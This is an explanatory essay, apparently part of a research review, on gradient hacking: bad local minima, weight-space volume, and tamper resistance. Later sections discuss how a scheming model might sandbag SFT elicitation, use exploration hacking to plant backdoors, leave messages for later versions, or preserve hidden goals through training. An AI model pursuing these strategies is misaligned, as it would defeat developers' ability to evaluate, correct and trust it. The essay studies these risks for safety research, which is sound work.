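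Unlike a saturated unit, this one passes x forward and the gradient backward. The slopes are zero because the errors on the three examples cancel. The unit therefore does useful work without changing, which most of the hand-built networks couldn't do. But nothing else in the network can improve either, and the protection ends when new data arrives. If the target for x = 1 changes from 1 to 2, the errors no longer cancel and all four weights start to move.

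Goldblum and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network of several layers. They first trained a linear classifier, which got 40.5 per cent of new images right, and then set the network's weights to imitate it. They also tried random starts with unusual biases.

| Starting weights | Loss at the start | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random start | 4.60 | 0.006 |
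| Copy of the linear classifier | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 31.2 | 2.33 |
| Random biases between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 |
| Random biases between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 |

A network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.30, so two of the starts with large biases ended slightly worse than guessing. ResNet-18's loss also stayed near 2.30 when it started from large biases or from all zeros, but reached 0.0001 from a standard start.

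The constructed minima are very sharp, meaning that the loss rises steeply around them. Goldblum and colleagues estimate the largest curvature at the copied classifier as about 113,600, compared with 24 where standard training ended. In the one-unit network the figures are about 102 and 1.6, mainly because the bias of 10 multiplies every change in v. Plain gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, which is about 0.02 for the one-unit network. At a learning rate of 0.1, a tiny disturbance in the steepest direction would grow about ninefold at every step. Gradient descent could stay at such a point with tiny steps, but would be unlikely to settle there with ordinary ones.

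Goldblum and colleagues conclude that bad local minima are more common than people had believed, and that networks avoid them because engineers have refined their starting weights and optimizers over many years. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) gives a theoretical example that also has arbitrarily bad local minima. In this example, SGD very probably ends at a local minimum if the network is small enough, but at a global one if it is large enough.

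Ordinary training can't bring a network that already has a low loss to most of these weights. Small enough gradient steps on fixed data never raise the loss, so a network with a loss of 0.006 won't drift to a minimum at 1.57, whatever it computes. If it could steer at all, it would have to steer among weights with equally low loss, toward ones from which a later stage of training would produce a particular outcome.

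### How much of weight space a behaviour takes up

The volume hypothesis holds that when several kinds of network fit the data equally well, SGD is more likely to find the kind that takes up more of weight space. If it's true, elaborate mechanisms that work only with precisely set weights should be rare in trained networks, and researchers could estimate how rare by measuring the volume they occupy.

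Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to do this. They start at a trained network's weights, move in a random direction u, and record the distance r(u) at which the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a small threshold. The volume of the region is proportional to the average of

r(u)ⁿ,

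where n is the number of weights. They also adjust the calculation so that it measures the region's share of the random distribution from which engineers draw starting weights.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing such a network at random is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. They compare this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The estimated probability is almost certainly too low, because the largest distances dominate the average and random sampling tends to miss them. With this many weights, a direction that allows 1 per cent more distance counts about 10 to the power of 134,000 times as much. They therefore sample flatter directions more often, using information that the Adam optimizer already collects, but they say they still don't know how close their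 estimate is to the true volume.

A tiny volume doesn't mean that training won't find a network, since training did find Pythia. Only comparisons are informative. For two kinds of network A and B with similarly low training loss,

log [P(A)/P(B)] = log [V(A)/V(B)] + log [D(A)/D(B)].

P is the chance that training ends in a region, V is the region's share of the starting distribution, and D measures how strongly training concentrates networks there. One of the milder forms of the volume hypothesis holds that the term with V is larger than the term with D.

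Scherlis and Belrose tested this on deliberately corrupted image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. They added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a separate "poison" set of images while it still learned the training set. At the end of training, the poisoned network took up less volume than a normal one, even when they measured volume using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume, which fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps.

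The result fits the expectation that corrupted networks are rarer. SGD still reached the poisoned network from an ordinary starting point because the researchers had added a term to the loss that led it there. The volume hypothesis applies when the two kinds of network have the same loss.

Evidence for the volume hypothesis is mixed. Some researchers sampled weights at random until a network fit its training data and found that it did poorly on new data. Others used a technique from molecular dynamics and got results that supported the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that these experiments had used different amounts of data. In simplified binary networks, they found that the advantage of gradient-based learning over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. Volume may therefore be a better guide to what training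 finds when the training set is large, though binary networks are very different from language models.

The volume around one resistant network may not show how much volume all resistant networks occupy. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that many small minima can together occupy a large volume. Even if one resistant network occupies a tiny region, there might be many others.

The regions that Scherlis and Belrose measure also group networks by their outputs, but networks with the same outputs can respond differently to training. For example, versions of the earlier network with two hidden units that differ only in the weight c belong to the same region, so the region's volume doesn't measure how common each response is.

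Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct measurement for later work, the share of starting weights from which training ends in a given behaviour. For a single ReLU unit that receives wx + c, with x between −1 and 1, the share is easy to calculate. The unit is off for every input if c < −|w|. If w and c come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, that happens in exactly a quarter of random starts. Engineers often start every bias at zero, in which case it never happens. For a language model that hides a goal from its trainers, nobody knows how to calculate the share, or even how to recognize the outcome reliably.

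### The argument from failed tamper resistance

One can also ask how hard people have found it to make resistant weights, rather than estimate how common such weights are. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* applies this question to a practical problem. Before releasing a model, developers may want to know whether it has a dangerous ability. They fine-tune it on questions with correct answers and then test it on similar questions, so that a model that has been answering badly on purpose will reveal what it can do. To hide the ability and be released, the model would have to make this fine-tuning fail.

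The post argues that this would be hard, from four premises:

- The model would need weights from which fine-tuning doesn't bring out the hidden ability.
- TAR searches for resistant weights directly, with full control of the optimizer and data, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo its protection.
- A model can act only through its activations and outputs. Developers can change those as well, along with the weights and the training procedure.
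- The model is about as intelligent as a person, so it has no great advantage over the developers, who also have meta-learning.

The post concludes that if developers with all these means can't find durable resistance, a model with fewer means should find it hard too. This claim is stronger than saying SGD is unlikely to find such weights by chance, because it covers a model that is trying to find them.

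The post lists several weaknesses in its argument. Developers usually add tamper resistance after pretraining, whereas a mesa-optimizer might emerge earlier and have longer to act. Deep Ignorance, which filters dangerous material out of the pretraining data, gives much more lasting resistance, though according to the post, filtering probably couldn't create a mesa-optimizer. Current tamper-resistance methods may also just be poor. The argument also doesn't cover other kinds of training, and it uses a broad definition of gradient hacking that doesn't require the model to preserve a goal.

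One commenter gave another reason to expect the same conclusion. If SGD approximates Bayesian learning, as some people conjecture, the right evidence can reverse anything a model has learned, and in supervised training the model doesn't control which evidence it sees. The commenter admitted this was far from a proof. Another replied that SGD with momentum behaves more like a cooling material, so a network might settle into a form that later training can't undo. They asked how anyone would use a loss function to make a network unlearn the general rule for modular addition.

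The commenters were more worried about exploration hacking, in which a model never tries an action that reinforcement learning would reward, as in Ngo's example. A model might use this tactic to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Supervised fine-tuning might fail to remove the backdoor unless the trainers knew the trigger, which would be in the training logs but perhaps impossible to find in practice. When one commenter called such influence over reinforcement learning well established, another asked for a source and said that their own attempt to elicit it hadn't worked very well.

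The answer depends on whether hiding an ability from one test is at least as hard as tamper resistance. In some ways it's easier, because TAR has to withstand many kinds of fine-tuning by people who may keep going for thousands of steps, while a model under test has to withstand only the procedure its developers use. The protection that Tamirisa and colleagues achieved with TAR would outlast a short test, but TAR also damaged the model's other abilities, which would make developers suspicious. Weaker methods don't last through a short test. MATS, a research training programme, lists a study that found that 16 steps of fine-tuning can easily undo state-of-the-art methods for removing knowledge.

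The premise about what developers can change is also weaker than it looks. Developers can make any change that a model could make to itself, but they have to think of it first. TAR's search is also restricted, because its first-order approximation ignores how the starting weights alter the updates, so a failure of TAR is only weak evidence about what a better search could find. Researchers are still working on better searches, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). If they succeed, open models will be safer to release, but the post's reassurance, which rests on their failures, will no longer hold.

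### What a capable model might do that a blind search can't

*Thoughts on gradient hacking* quotes an earlier, opposite view from Hubinger, who wrote that he didn't think gradient hacking was "actually that difficult once your deceptive model comes up with it as a strategy". On this view, the failures of SGD and meta-learning are weak evidence, because both search without any understanding of the target.

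Goldblum's experiment somewhat supports this. Standard training never ended at the copied classifier, but people who understood ReLU found it with a short proof. The designer in Bakman and colleagues' theorem likewise calculates the weights that one update will turn harmful. In both cases, however, somebody wrote the weights directly into the network. A model in training can't do that, so it also needs a way to reach such weights.

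Ngo considered what would happen if an agent tried to protect a trait by repeatedly failing on purpose. He expected training to weaken either its commitment to failing or its ability to notice that the trait had changed. But he thought this might be slow if the agent were intelligent and determined, because many slightly altered versions of it would also see the point of gradient hacking and watch for changes. The early stages would be the hardest, since the agent's weights would still be close to ones that don't hack. He suggested that an agent could get through them by leaving messages for later versions to read. An agent couldn't do this if training reset its memory and environment after every episode.

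Hubinger replied that he was most concerned about a deceptive model with nearly perfect loss. Such a model would have to resist only SGD's random drift and its general bias toward some weights over others. Ngo doubted that advanced models would ever reach nearly perfect loss, because trainers can keep giving them harder tasks.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines deceptive alignment at length, particularly in models that want power later. According to one argument, such a model could keep its goals because once it aims for high reward, for whatever reason, it already aims at what training reinforces. Training would then improve its abilities without changing its goal. Carlsmith calls this the crystallization hypothesis and doubts it because a network's goals and abilities may not be separate parts.

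Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. A machine adjusts the man's brain after every brick to make him stack better. Carlsmith thinks the man would probably come to love good brick-stacking and be revolted by bad work, rather than remain the same altruist with an extra skill.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a further objection. If a wide range of goals would lead a model to perform well for the sake of later power, the loss doesn't distinguish between them, and nothing would stop a model that wants paperclips from drifting into one that wants staples. A model that foresaw this might have no reason to perform well in training. Carlsmith allows that a model might tolerate small changes to its goals, as people do with their own values, or might expect worse changes if it resisted.

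A model would need what Carlsmith calls introspective methods, which include Hubinger's check, to stop the drift. In an example he takes from Xu, a model with the objective "eat apples" replaces a number n throughout its calculations with n × (length of the objective) / 10. The objective has ten characters, so n keeps its value, but if training changes the objective's length, many calculations fail at once. Training could easily get around this by changing the objective to "eat grapes", which also has ten characters, or by adjusting the 10. Carlsmith thinks such methods would be "pretty hard", at least for models that aren't "wildly superhuman".

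Carlsmith's doubts therefore agree with the post on tamper resistance for models of about human ability. A much more capable model might do better, but expecting it to succeed means assuming that it can find out enough about its own weights, that its outputs can move them to the intended values, and that the part doing the steering survives the updates.

### Whether one failure can support both arguments

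TAR's failure is equally compatible with two explanations. Either no durable resistant weights exist, in which case intelligence wouldn't help, or they exist and TAR can't find them. A simple calculation shows that the failure doesn't favor either explanation.

Suppose, for illustration, that before TAR was tried someone thought three possibilities equally likely: no such weights exist, they exist and TAR would find them nine times out of ten, or they exist and only a far more capable searcher would find them. After TAR fails, the probabilities become about 48, 5 and 48 per cent. The chance that a search like TAR's could find the weights has dropped from 33 to 5 per cent, and the chance that a far more capable searcher could find them has dropped from 67 to 52 per cent. The failure is therefore strong evidence that models that search no better than TAR couldn't find the weights, and weak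 evidence that more capable models couldn't.

The evidence also bears more on hiding an ability than on keeping a goal. When developers fine-tune a model on correct answers, every deliberately wrong answer raises the loss. Carlsmith expects this would plausibly remove a model's motive for answering badly, unless the model could resist the gradient. TAR faces the same kind of pressure, because the fine-tuning it has to survive targets what it protects. A model that keeps a goal by performing well faces drift rather than this pressure, and TAR's failure is little evidence about whether a goal would survive drift.

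Carlsmith suggests experiments that come closer. One, from Hubinger and colleagues, trains a model to misbehave whenever a label indicates that it is in use, then tests whether the misbehaviour survives further training to be helpful and honest. Another is a contest in which a red team of people and AI assistants builds a hidden behaviour into a model, and a blue team tries to train it away, perhaps without access to the inputs that trigger it. If the red team won, it would show that trained weights can keep a hidden behaviour even when people try to train it away. To test whether a model could do this to itself, the experimenters would have to remove the red team's access to the weights and let the model act only through its outputs during training.
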